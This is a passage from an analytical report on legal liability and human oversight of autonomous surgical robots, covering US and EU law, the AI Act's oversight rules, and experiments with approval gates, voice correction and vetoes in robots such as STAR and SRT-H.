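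The Washington Supreme Court described credentialing as part of a hospital's own duty to its patients, separate from the surgeon's. In the bile duct case, the patient's lawyers would therefore ask what the hospital required before letting the surgeon supervise a robot that cuts by itself. Experience with a teleoperated robot may not be enough, since watching for a machine's errors is a different skill from operating.

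European hospitals can face stricter rules. In 2000 a faulty heated mattress burned a 13-year-old boy during surgery at the university hospital in Besançon, France. French law made public hospitals liable for defective equipment even when they had done nothing wrong. In *Dutrueux* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a country may keep such a rule as long as the manufacturer can also be held liable. A patient injured by a defective robot at a French public hospital may therefore have a claim against the hospital, even if its staff made no mistake.

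### The manufacturer in an American court

American product liability law recognises three kinds of defect. A robot has a *manufacturing defect* if it departs from its intended design, for instance because it left the factory with a loose camera. A *design defect* is an unreasonable weakness shared by every robot of that model, such as software that confuses two ducts when the light changes. A *warning defect* is the manufacturer's failure to give adequate instructions or disclose a danger. The rules on design and warning defects vary between states.

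If the robot strayed, a design defect claim is probably the most natural one for the bile duct patient, and also the most expensive. In many states he would need an engineer to show that a safer design was feasible, and perhaps to examine the software. In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*, Roland Mracek sued Intuitive over injuries he suffered after a prostate operation in 2005. The da Vinci had displayed error messages during the operation and the team could not get it working, so the surgeon finished with ordinary keyhole instruments. A federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed the claim in 2009 because Mracek had no expert to identify a defect or connect it to his injuries, and an appeal court agreed. A robot that worked smoothly but cut the wrong duct could be even harder to prove defective, because there would be no visible breakdown to point to.

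The *learned intermediary doctrine* limits claims that a manufacturer failed to warn a patient. A manufacturer normally has to warn the people its product may harm, but with medical products it can usually meet that duty by warning the doctor, who knows both the product and the patient and decides what to tell the patient. If the robot's maker told the surgeon that its camera could not reliably distinguish ducts in an inflamed gallbladder, the patient could not complain that the company had failed to tell him too. The doctrine does not protect the company against a claim that the design itself was defective.

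In *Taylor*, the trial jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning or instructing the surgeon. Intuitive argued that warning the surgeon had also fulfilled any duty to warn the hospital. The Washington Supreme Court rejected this argument because a surgeon has a duty to pass warnings on to patients but not to the hospital, which needs to know the risks to decide who may use the robot. The court threw out the verdict for Intuitive and ordered a new trial.

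The court also held that the new jury should judge the warnings under strict liability. Jurors would then decide whether the warnings were adequate, regardless of how carefully the company had behaved, which would matter under negligence. Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers' Duty to Warn*, calls the decision an unwarranted expansion of the law. The law firm Morrison Foerster considers it an outlier that other states are unlikely to follow.

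Intuitive's own expert had testified that the surgeon was negligent, and the court allowed the jury at the retrial to consider whether his negligence was a *superseding cause*, meaning a later act so unexpected that it ends the manufacturer's liability. The maker of the bile duct robot could try the same defence if the surgeon had ignored an explicit warning. It would have more trouble if she had merely trusted a mark that the software displayed as reliable, because a manufacturer should expect surgeons to do that.

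The learned intermediary doctrine rests on the assumption that a doctor will use independent judgement. This is reasonable when a surgeon chooses a robot and reviews its plan, but hardly so when the surgeon has half a second to react to a cut. The more decisions a robot makes during an operation, the stronger the patient's argument that warning the surgeon could not have protected the patient.

### Getting a robot onto the American market

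The FDA authorises medical devices by three main routes:

- *510(k) clearance*: the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. The da Vinci took this route in 2000, and most surgical robots have followed it.
- *De Novo classification*: the device is new in kind, but its risk is low or moderate. The AquaBeam waterjet entered the market this way in 2017.
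- *Premarket approval*: the FDA itself reviews evidence that a high-risk device is safe and effective, usually including clinical trials.

A device's regulatory route affects whether a patient can sue its maker. The US Supreme Court has held that premarket approval blocks most state-law claims about a device's design and warnings. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had earlier allowed such claims against a 510(k) device, because the FDA had compared that device with an older one without setting specific safety requirements for it. The Taylor family could therefore sue over a da Vinci, which is a 510(k) device. If a future autonomous robot needed premarket approval, its maker would face tougher testing, but patients might lose most of their product claims.

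No federal statute expressly requires a human to operate or supervise a surgical robot. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act regulates the device and what its manufacturer claims about it, and leaves the practice of medicine largely to the states. Human supervision enters the law indirectly. A manufacturer may describe the device as for use under a surgeon's supervision, and the FDA then authorises it for that use. FDA rules also restrict many devices to use by or on the order of a licensed practitioner. State laws allow only licensed people to practise medicine, and a robot cannot hold a licence.

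These rules could allow much looser supervision than surgeons now give. The FDA authorised Aletta, the blood-drawing robot, with one person overseeing up to three machines. A manufacturer that wanted the same arrangement for gallbladder surgery would have to persuade the FDA that it was safe, but would not need Congress to change the law.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, changes patients' legal position in Europe. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Robots already in use by then stay under the 1985 directive it replaces.

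Both directives impose liability without fault, so the patient does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. The patient must still prove that the robot was defective, that he or she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The new directive expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. When judging a product's safety, courts must also consider the effects of its ability to keep learning after it is sold.

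Much of the change concerns evidence. The patient first has to present enough facts to make his claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. In the bile duct case, that could include the robot's logs, the video on which the software based its mark and the results of the company's own tests on inflamed gallbladders. The court must presume that the robot was defective in any of these situations:

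- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The patient shows that the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.
- The patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the injury during foreseeable use.

A further presumption may matter most for autonomous robots. If technical or scientific complexity still makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove a defect, and the patient shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume it. The court can presume causation in the same way. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, mention innovative medical devices, machine learning and the need to explain how an AI system works internally as sources of such difficulty. A patient in Mracek's position would have a better chance under these rules, though he would still need some evidence that a defect was likely.

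The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. It can also argue that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available, although member states may exclude this defence in some circumstances. If a defect contributed to the injury, a mistake by the surgeon does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. The manufacturer has to pay the patient and then try to recover a share from the surgeon or the hospital. This is better for the patient than the American superseding-cause defence, which can leave the patient with no claim against the manufacturer.

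These rules cover claims against manufacturers and certain other businesses in the supply chain, but not negligence claims against surgeons and hospitals. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to ease the burden of proof in fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025. A European patient may therefore find it easier to get evidence from the robot's maker than from the hospital where he was injured.

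### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the closest that either legal system comes to a general duty to keep humans in control. It applies to a surgical robot that meets two conditions. First, the robot's software must be an AI system, meaning that it infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Software that identifies a bile duct with a neural network qualifies, but a program that only follows fixed coordinates may not. Second, the AI must be high-risk. Under Article 6(1), it is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I and needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Section A of that annex lists the Medical Device Regulation, and surgical robots that cut tissue normally need such an assessment.

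Article 14 then requires the manufacturer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must match the risk, the level of autonomy and the setting. The manufacturer either builds them into the robot or specifies them for the hospital to put in place. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the robot must be able to do the following:

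- *Understand and monitor.* The surgeon must be able to understand what the robot can and cannot do, and to spot anomalies and unexpected behaviour. If the software performs poorly on inflamed tissue, she needs to know that before she accepts its mark.
- *Resist over-reliance.* She must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A screen that showed every mark with the same bright outline, however doubtful the software's answer, would work against this.
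- *Interpret.* She must be able to read the output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools are available.
- *Decline or override.* She must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Nobody can reverse a cut, so for this step the power to refuse has to come before the blade moves.
- *Intervene and stop.* She must be able to interrupt the robot with a stop button or similar control that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Freezing with a blade halfway through a duct might not count as safe.

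Article 14 does not require a robot to wait for a surgeon's approval before acting. A robot that acts immediately could comply if the surgeon watching it can intervene effectively. The article does not specify how much time the surgeon must have to react, so the manufacturer has to justify the time its design allows. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

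The Act could help an injured patient claim compensation under the new Product Liability Directive, although it does not itself entitle him to any. Under the Directive, a robot that does not meet a mandatory safety rule may be presumed defective. If the robot's stop control did not meet Article 14, the patient could argue that the manufacturer had broken a rule meant to prevent injuries like his.

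He could not use that argument yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The official journal published the amending law on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and the law took effect three days later. The 2028 date applies to AI in regulated products, and a table by the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL expressly includes medical devices among them. The rules apply to stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring, from 2 December 2027.

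The European Union's Omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety component. The recitals exclude AI intended solely for convenience, performance optimisation or similar purposes, and they make the manufacturer's stated purpose decisive. A company might therefore present duct recognition as an aid to efficiency, but that argument would be weak when the software guides a blade, particularly if the software is itself a medical device.

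The place of medical devices in the AI Act may change again. During the negotiations, machinery was exempted from direct application of the Act but medical devices were not, as an analysis on Mondaq pointed out. The final text lets the Commission limit particular duties under the Act where the device rules already give equivalent protection. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would go further and make the device rules the primary framework by moving medical devices from Section A of Annex I to Section B (Taylor Wessing, 2026).

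The Omnibus has already made that change for machinery. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, only a few provisions of the Act now apply to machinery directly, and the Commission must write the high-risk requirements into the machinery rules instead. If Parliament and the member states accept the proposal for medical devices, Article 14 would no longer bind the makers of surgical robots directly. Their duty to provide for human oversight would then depend on what the Commission put into the device rules.

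### How the answer shifts as autonomy rises

After an injury, lawyers need to know what each person was supposed to be doing. *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022) adapts the six-level autonomy scale to answer this for surgery, and divides the work into performance, oversight and support. As autonomy rises, the surgeon performs less and oversees more, while the robot's role changes in the opposite direction.

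| Levels | Type of control | The surgeon's role | The robot's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Shared | Performs the operation with the robot's help | Steadies the instrument, or resists near fragile tissue |
| 2 | Teleoperated | Performs the operation from a console | Reproduces the surgeon's movements |
| 3–4 | Supervisory | Settles the strategy and oversees its execution | Performs parts of the operation |
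| 5 | Full autonomy, not yet available | Oversees | Performs the operation |

Support staff stay essential at every level. They position the patient, place sensors and enter settings, and a mistake in any of these can make an accurate robot cut in the wrong place.

The map's roles are useful, but its level numbers do not match those in other studies. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues put the teleoperated da Vinci at Level 2, while Lee and colleagues put such robots at Level 1. Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2021) stated in an earlier letter, *A human in the loop in surgery automation*, that most surgical robots were at Level 3, but Lee and colleagues later found very few at that level. A contract or court that referred to "a Level 2 robot" would have to specify which scale.

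The map suggests that the bile duct case would change with the robot's level of autonomy. If the robot had only copied the surgeon's hand movements, the patient would mainly have to show that she moved carelessly, unless the machine malfunctioned. With a supervised robot, he would have to examine how she approved and watched the cut, as well as the software that proposed it. If the robot had chosen and made the cut without her approval, she might still be at fault for selecting the robot for this patient or ignoring an alarm, but the claim against the manufacturer would become much more important. The hospital's share of responsibility need not shrink at any level, because somebody has to train the supervisor and maintain the robot.

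Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues describe two disputes that complicate this division. In the first, a surgeon accused of misusing the robot may reply that the manufacturer trained her badly, and courts have no agreed training standard for judging that claim. In the second, the robot stalls without hurting anyone, but the patient is injured while the surgeon finishes by hand. The robot's failure forced her to take over, but her inexperience or the time lost in taking over may have caused the harm.

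One proposal is *Robo-Terms*, standard clauses that would assign responsibilities at each stage of a robot's use. They are modelled on Incoterms, the standard terms traders use to settle who bears the costs and risks of shipping goods. Such clauses could prevent some disputes between hospitals and manufacturers. They could not settle a patient's claim, because the patient did not sign the contract and the new Product Liability Directive forbids manufacturers to exclude their liability to injured people by contract.

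### Whom the public would blame

*Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (Jamjoom, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of iRobotSurgeon, a survey of public opinion. In 2020, 2,191 people in 78 countries read five short stories in which a patient was harmed. For each story, they chose whether the surgeon, the manufacturer, the hospital or another party was most responsible. The researchers recruited participants through social media and Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, where they paid a dollar per response.

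| What happened | Most common choice |
|---|---|
| A surgeon operating remotely cuts a major blood vessel | The operating surgeon, 67.6% |
| A robotic telescope gives the surgeon false information, and a vessel is cut | Manufacturer, 69.6% |
| A robot misplaces a spinal screw despite correct programming by the surgeon | Manufacturer, 63.4% |
| A robot replaces a hip as planned under supervision, but the pain gets worse | Surgeon, 45.6% |
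| A robot that makes all the decisions cannot manage a complication | Manufacturer, 36.7%; surgeon, 33.4%; hospital, 23.3% |

The spinal screw story is the closest to a case in which a robot strays from a correct plan and cuts a bile duct. Most respondents blamed the manufacturer in that story, even though a surgeon was supervising. No story involved a surgeon approving a plan that the software had got wrong, so the survey does not show how people would judge that mistake.

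Jamjoom and colleagues conclude that people blamed surgeons less as robots took over decisions, but still blamed them when they had no part in the decisions. They see this as support for the worry that surgeons will serve as moral crumple zones. Their stories are weak evidence for that conclusion. The surgeon recommended and supervised the hip replacement, and in the last story a surgeon referred the patient for the robotic procedure, so respondents may have blamed these surgeons for those actions.

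The type of failure seems to have mattered at least as much as autonomy. The surgeon was in control in both of the first two stories, yet most people blamed the surgeon in one and the manufacturer in the other, where the equipment had given false information. In the hip story the robot worked as intended, and only about 14 per cent blamed its maker. Since both the type of failure and the robot's autonomy changed from story to story, the survey cannot separate their effects.

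The sample also overrepresented men, highly educated people and people with medical training, and 27 countries supplied only one response each. Healthcare workers were slightly more likely to blame surgeons. Respondents could pick only one party, although a court can divide responsibility among several. Of the 811 answers that named another party, 166 had comments that more than one party was responsible, and 308 had comments that nobody was.

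Public opinion can affect verdicts in American trials, though not the law itself, because jurors often decide who was at fault. If jurors think as these respondents did, the bile duct patient would have a stronger case against the manufacturer if he proved that the robot departed from its plan than if he showed only that the operation turned out badly. He would need the robot's record of its planned and actual cuts to prove the departure.

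## How a surgeon approves, steers and vetoes the robot's actions

A surgeon can control a partly autonomous robot in several ways, which differ mainly in how often she has to act. She may share control of each movement with the robot, hold down a switch while it works, approve each plan before the robot carries it out, correct the robot by speaking to it, or watch and stop it if something looks wrong. Which errors she can stop depends on what she can see and what the control lets her change.

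### Sharing each movement

In shared control, the surgeon and the robot both influence the same instrument throughout a movement. The surgeon watches the camera image and, in many designs, feels the robot's resistance through the handle. In the simplest version, the software limits the force the instrument can apply or keeps it inside a boundary called a virtual fixture. The software doesn't change the surgeon's movements until they reach one of these limits.

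*Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* describes this kind of guided motion in operations on newborns with an abnormal connection between the windpipe and the gullet. To sew the gullet, the surgeon has to loop thread in a very small space. The surgeon moves the instrument to make the loops, while the software limits the directions in which it can move. Surgeons found the task less physically demanding and finished it sooner with this guidance.

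A limit stops only the errors its designers anticipated. A force cap prevents a hard push, but an electric cutting tool needs hardly any force to cut the wrong tissue. A misplaced boundary can guide the surgeon's hand away from where it should go.

In a more tightly coupled version, the computer adds the two forces together. Zhang, Handwerker and Varga (2026), in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics*, simulated an instrument that moves according to this sum:

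total force = human's force + robot's force

If the human pushes left with 0.03 newtons and the robot pushes right with 0.03 newtons, the net force on the instrument is zero. The human and the robot can each apply up to 0.04 newtons along each axis, so the robot could cancel even the human's hardest push. Ficuciello and colleagues want the surgeon to be able to override a robot that resists her hand, and a design like this would need a separate control for that.

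Zhang and colleagues trained some robot programs with a fixed mathematical model of the human and others with a simulated partner that was learning at the same time. Two real operators then steered the instrument around a rigid obstacle with each kind of program. The programs trained with the learning partner pushed against the operators more, while those trained with the fixed model were faster and succeeded in every recorded trial. The test involved only two operators and no tissue, so it provides limited evidence about surgery, but it suggests that a robot can oppose its user because of the partner it trained with.

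Shared control can also mean that the surgeon and robot do different parts of a task. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviews 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon. In one, the robot pulled tissue taut while the surgeon cut it, and performance was better than with teleoperation alone. In another, the robot took over some of the needle handling when it sensed a particular force or rotation, which shortened suturing by 20 per cent. None of the 32 studies used a living patient or animal. About seven in ten concerned moving the camera, where a mistake spoils the surgeon's view but doesn't usually injure anyone.

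### A switch the surgeon has to hold down

A robot with a hold-to-run switch moves on its own, but only while somebody keeps the switch pressed. People who program industrial robots often work this way. Surgeons are used to a similar control, because an electric cutting instrument typically carries current only while they press a pedal or button.

The surgeon watches the instrument at work and holds down a switch to let the robot continue. She can't use the switch to change the robot's speed or direction. Releasing it to stop the robot is quicker than finding a stop button, and works even if she faints or someone calls her away.

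A pressed switch does not guarantee that the surgeon is watching the robot, because a surgeon can hold a pedal down out of habit while looking at another screen. Letting go may also leave the instrument in a bad position, for example with a needle halfway through the bowel wall.

Published accounts of autonomous soft-tissue surgery contain little about such switches. The closest arrangement is in the kidney experiments described below. The robot could move the cutting tool, but its software could not control the generator that supplied the cutting current, so a person had to enable the generator by hand.

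### Approving the plan for a row of stitches

With an approval gate, the surgeon makes only one decision per plan. The longest record of this form of control in soft tissue comes from STAR (Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot), the bowel-stitching robot that Ficuciello and colleagues compared with ROBODOC.

In 2016, Children's National announced the first results in *Supervised Autonomous In Vivo Robotic Surgery on Soft Tissues is Feasible*, which described the surgeon as a supervisor who no longer performed the procedure by hand. However, *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) reports that the operator had to monitor every sub-step and that the robot completed only 57.8 per cent of the stitches without an adjustment.

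Saeidi and colleagues built a later version that works through small openings in the abdomen and needs fewer decisions from the operator:

1. The software follows fluorescent markers on the bowel and waits for a pause in the animal's breathing.
2. It generates two plans, one with evenly spaced stitches and one with extra stitches at the corners, where leaks are more likely. It discards any plan that would make the tool collide with the tissue.
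3. The operator chooses and approves a plan.
4. The robot places a stitch, waits for an assistant to clear the loose thread and pulls the stitch tight.
5. The robot scans the bowel again. If the tissue has moved more than 3 mm, the software tells the operator to start a new plan. Otherwise it suggests keeping the old one.
6. If a stitch misses, the operator adjusts the tool's position on the screen and has the robot repeat it.

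The last step turned out to be a large part of the job.

| | Artificial bowel | Living pigs |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel joins | 5 | 4 |
| Stitches | 118 | 86 |
| Corrections by the operator | 20 | 29 |
| Placed correctly at the first attempt | 83% | 66% |
| Average size of a correction | 3.1 mm | 3.85 mm |
| Largest correction | 6.0 mm | 8.15 mm |

The average correction in the pigs was larger than the planned 3 mm gap between stitches. Rivero-Moreno and colleagues describe STAR as needing only human approval of the plan, which fits poorly with 29 corrections in 86 stitches. In these operations, the surgeon could approve a good plan and still have to deal with a stitch that missed, because swelling, the animals' small size and a bending tool all shifted the needle from its planned position.

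In the one pig sewn by hand for comparison, the surgeon also had to reposition the needle, 9 times in 21 stitches. On artificial bowel, surgeons repositioned it more often than STAR did. The corrections STAR needed mean that plan approval alone was too little control, but not that STAR sews poorly.

Saeidi and colleagues tightened that control for the living animals by moving approval from the whole plan to each stitch. The operator fine-tuned the robot's position before the first stitch and then approved each firing of the needle. The operations averaged 62 minutes, including about 10 minutes of supervision and 8.5 of planning. The surgeon's comparison operation took 26 minutes.

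The pigs survived the planned week, and the wounds healed similarly whether STAR or the surgeon had operated. When the researchers put the joins under pressure, the surgeon's work and two of STAR's four joins held to the test's limit of 1.2 pounds per square inch. STAR's other two gave way at 0.12 and 0.23.

The review *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* still ranks STAR as the most advanced preclinical example of a robot performing parts of an operation under supervision. It reports STAR's more even stitching as a finding from the pig experiments, but Saeidi and colleagues made their main measurements of stitch spacing and depth on artificial bowel, partly because they could not take them in the pigs after a week of healing.

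### Approving each cut around a kidney tumour

*Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues, September 2026) describes a Johns Hopkins University robot with an approval gate designed around the difference between a bad stitch and a cut into a tumour. A bad stitch is visible, and the surgeon can usually redo it.

A partial nephrectomy removes a kidney tumour together with a thin layer of healthy tissue, called the margin, and leaves the rest of the kidney in place. If a pathologist finds cancer cells on the outside of the removed piece, the margin is positive, and some cancer may remain in the patient. The robot aims for a margin of 6 mm. One of its two arms carries a depth camera and an electric cutting needle, and the other carries a vacuum cup that lifts the tumour.

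The main technical problem is that margin tissue hides the tumour once the robot starts cutting underneath it. The kidney has also changed shape since the scan before the operation. Kilmer and colleagues therefore trained a neural network for each patient's kidney to infer the hidden anatomy from the visible surface. For training, they used the patient's CT scan to simulate about 10,000 states in which the kidney was partly cut and pulled out of shape. Before each cut, the network receives a new surface scan and estimates where the tumour, the margin and the rest of the kidney lie.

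A separate program with 15 fixed states controls the order of events.

| State | What the robot does | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records the arms' starting positions | |
| 2–4 | Positions the camera, scans the surface and estimates the anatomy beneath it | Clicks on the kidney in the first image, so that the software can separate it from the background |
| 5 | Plans the first incision, a ring around the tumour | Approves the plan, or rejects it and sends the robot back to State 2 |
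| 6–8 | Raises the cutting tool's wrist, makes the incision and lowers the wrist | Watches |
| 9–10 | Grips the tumour with the vacuum cup and lifts it slightly, then returns to State 2 for a new scan | Watches |
| 11 | Plans the next cut underneath the tumour, about 3 mm further on | Approves the plan, or rejects it and sends the robot back to State 2 |
| 12 | Makes the cut while drawing the tumour further away, then returns to State 2 | Watches, and confirms when the tumour is out |
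| 13–15 | Withdraws the cutting tool, releases the tumour and returns the vacuum arm to its starting position | |

A tumour needs one deep cut for every 3 mm of its width, so a tumour 27 mm wide needs nine, each with its own scan, plan and approval.

At each gate, the supervisor sees a three-dimensional picture of the estimated anatomy with the proposed cut drawn on it. The cutting arm does not move until she accepts the plan. If she rejects it, the robot scans the kidney again and the software plans from the new scan. Rescanning makes sense when the picture is wrong, because redrawing the cut would not correct the anatomy beneath it. Kilmer and colleagues call the gate their main protection against an unintended cut, and back it up with stop controls and speed limits.

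They also explain why they did not use end-to-end learning, in which a neural network turns camera images directly into movements. Such a robot can do well by detecting and correcting its mistakes. But a cut into a tumour may look like any other cut, and the team may learn of it only when the pathologist reports hours or days later. By then cancer cells may have spilled, which the robot cannot undo, so somebody has to catch the mistake in the plan, before the robot makes the cut.

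This is a good argument for having a plan to inspect. It also assumes that the supervisor can recognise a bad one.

### What the gate caught, and what it could miss

Kilmer and colleagues tested the robot on hydrogel phantoms, water-based models that they cast from the CT scans of four patients. It removed eight tumours, two from each patient's model, with 77 cuts, none of which entered a tumour. The margin had a mean absolute error of 1.61 mm from the planned 6 mm, and its thinnest point averaged just over 2 mm.

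The supervisor asked for a new plan 20 times. If each request followed a plan on the screen, she turned down about one plan in five. Two of the operations had no rejections, while one had eight. The vacuum cup also lost its grip three times, and a person reattached it by hand. The eight successes therefore reflect the work of both the robot and the supervisor. Because the rejected plans were never carried out, nobody knows how many would have reached the tumour.

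Most of the rejections had a cause that the supervisor could see. The software had mistaken some of the background for kidney, which distorted the estimated anatomy so much that it plainly didn't match the organ on the table. A small error deep in the tissue would be much harder to spot. When Kilmer and colleagues compared the network's estimates with CT scans at 16 stages of cutting, the estimated centre of the tumour was off by 2.13 mm on average. A tumour drawn 2 or 3 mm from its true position, underneath intact tissue, still looks plausible. The supervisor can't see into the tissue and has no second image to check the estimate against before she approves the cut.

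The surgeon approves only the plan, not the movement that follows, and the tissue can shift after the scan. In the experiments, the vacuum cup sucked in part of the tumour, something the simulated training examples had not included.

Kilmer and colleagues suggest two improvements. The network can estimate its uncertainty, and a high estimate could trigger a new scan without waiting for the supervisor to notice a problem. Ultrasound or fluorescent imaging could also show the surgeon when a second source disagrees with the network's picture. The second idea seems more valuable because it would give her independent evidence where she has the least.

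A kidney surgeon also removed one tumour from each of the four models, without cutting into any of the tumours. The surgeon followed no fixed margin, came within about 0.6 mm of the tumour at the closest point and removed less than half as much healthy kidney as the robot. The surgeon took under 4 minutes, while the robot took 12 and spent much of that time moving between scanning and cutting positions. Surgeons usually clamp the kidney's blood supply for this step, so the extra minutes would usually leave a patient's kidney without blood for longer.

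The phantoms made the task easier because they did not bleed and the tumour was exactly the size and shape it had been on the scan. Kilmer and colleagues plan to move on to living pigs with tumours. They expect keyhole surgery to need a substantially different robot, because smoke, fat and neighbouring organs would interfere with the scan.

### Correcting the robot in words

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), a group that includes several of the same researchers, took nearly the opposite approach in *SRT-H*. They let a robot learn from demonstrations and correct itself as it worked. The robot clipped and cut the duct and the artery, a stage of gallbladder removal in which New Atlas counts 17 separate tasks.

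Two neural networks, called policies, determine what the robot does in each situation. The high-level policy plans in words, producing a task instruction, which names the next job, and a corrective instruction, such as "move the right gripper away from me". It also sets a flag that determines which of the two instructions the low-level policy receives. The low-level policy turns that instruction into movements. If a gripper misses the gallbladder, the flag should switch to "true", which sends the correction, and the robot should try again from a better position.

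The project's website, also titled *SRT-H* (2025), explains how the robot learned to do this. The researchers recorded about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders. They performed the task normally in some, but in others they deliberately put the robot in a bad position, such as with its grippers misaligned, and then demonstrated how to recover. Videos on the site show the robot recovering from a missed grasp and from overshooting with a clip. In one video, the clip applier goes for both tubes at once before a corrective instruction redirects it to one.

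Kim and colleagues tested the robot on eight previously unseen gallbladders outside the body. It completed the stage on all eight without human intervention.

The low-level policy takes instructions in words, so a person can give them too. Danford (2025) reports that the robot responded to live voice commands such as "grab the gallbladder head". The surgeon would watch the ordinary camera image and speak when she disliked what she saw, and her instruction would replace the one from the high-level policy. This suits small, visible errors, which she could correct without taking over the controls. The *SRT-H* site proposes using such interventions to train the robot further. The robot's own instructions also give her a hint of what it will try next.

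Speech is poorly suited to commands that must be quick or exact. A sentence takes a second or two to say, and a blade can cross a duct in that time. "A bit to the left" doesn't specify a distance, and "left" could mean the surgeon's left or the patient's. The software may also misrecognise a command. One voice-controlled camera in Colan and colleagues' review gave audio feedback to confirm each command it recognised, which helps with such errors but adds delay. The surgeon may also ask for a movement that the low-level policy never learned, and would have to watch the result to find out how the policy interpreted the request.

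The eight successful runs measure how well the robot corrected itself. Nobody intervened in them, so they don't test the surgeon's control over the robot. To test spoken correction, researchers would have to introduce errors deliberately and count how many the surgeon fixed in time and how many she made worse.

Kilmer and colleagues acknowledge that SRT-H adapts impressively, and their objection applies mainly to errors that nobody can see. Errors in gallbladder surgery vary in how serious and reversible they are. A missed grasp delays the operation by a few seconds, and the surgeon can see and still correct a clip heading for the wrong tube, but a cut through the common bile duct is harmful and irreversible. A robot like SRT-H could reasonably grasp and position without approval, then wait for the surgeon's approval before closing the scissors.

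Designers can also put fixed checks inside a robot that learns. *AGRO-SUVIDE* (2026) describes a robot for removing unwanted tissue that learns its skills from one expert demonstration. Each skill has conditions, based on the camera image and the positions of the arms, that must hold before it starts and after it ends. Engineers could make the robot wait for a surgeon's approval between skills. The paper also adopts the term "augmented dexterity", which the roboticist Ken Goldberg and Gary Guthart of Intuitive have proposed as a more palatable alternative to "supervised autonomy". The term covers robots that sew, tie knots and remove tumours, so a hospital buying one would still have to ask which of its actions need a surgeon's approval.

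### Watching with nothing but a veto

A surgeon who can only veto the robot's actions is on the loop. She may see only the live image, not the robot's plan for its next movement. Her command halts the robot but does not tell it what it did wrong or what to do instead. If SRT-H ran in a hospital as it did in its eight tests, with a surgeon standing by, she would have only this veto.

The kidney experiments unintentionally illustrate the limits of a veto. For comparison, Kilmer and colleagues ran a simpler version of their robot that scanned the kidney once, at the start, and then assumed that the tumour kept its shape and moved rigidly with the vacuum cup. Because this version took no further scans, asking it for a new plan would not have given the supervisor a better one, and the main remedy left was to stop the robot.

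The robot failed in all four attempts. In one, the supervisor saw the cutting tip getting too close to the vacuum cup and stopped the robot before they collided. In the other three, the robot cut into the tumour and the operation ran to the end. The tissue had stretched as the cup pulled on it, so the margin was thinner than the software assumed. The researchers were testing the software, not the supervisor, who may have let the comparison continue. Still, the supervisor vetoed only a visible collision between two tools and not the cuts into the tumour, which happened out of sight and would have mattered to a patient.

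A veto suits actions where the surgeon can spot errors early and the errors do little harm before the robot stops, such as moving a camera or holding back a fold of tissue. It is a weak control for a cut near a hidden tumour, even if the surgeon is attentive.

### How much eight successes in eight can show

Both Johns Hopkins robots succeeded eight times out of eight, and "100 per cent" appears in both papers. Eight trials are too few to establish a low failure rate. Suppose a robot fails in a share *p* of its operations, and each operation is independent of the others. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

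*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 8 this gives about 31 per cent. A robot that failed in 30 per cent of operations would have about a 6 per cent chance of completing eight without a failure, so the trials can't confidently rule out a failure rate that high.

Counting cuts instead of operations barely changes the upper bound on the risk of a failed operation. All 77 cuts succeeded, which puts the bound on failures per cut at about 4 per cent. But an operation took nearly ten cuts on average, and one bad cut is enough to leave cancer behind. A 4 per cent risk at each of ten cuts adds up to roughly a one in three chance of spoiling the operation.

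The cuts weren't independent either, because each one changes the shape of the tissue for the next, as Kilmer and colleagues point out. They also caution against treating two operations on copies of the same patient's kidney as separate evidence. If only the four different kidneys count, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 53 per cent.

Kilmer and colleagues cite a 5.5 per cent rate of positive margins in patients who have this operation now. Showing with the same confidence that the robot's rate is lower would take 53 independent operations in a row without a positive margin, and showing that it is below 1 per cent would take 299. The operations would also have to be on patients, or on something much closer to a patient than hydrogel, because the formula limits the failure rate only under the conditions of the trials. For example, STAR's operators had to correct 17 per cent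 of stitches on artificial bowel but 34 per cent in living pigs.

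## Whether a supervising surgeon can notice an error and take over in time

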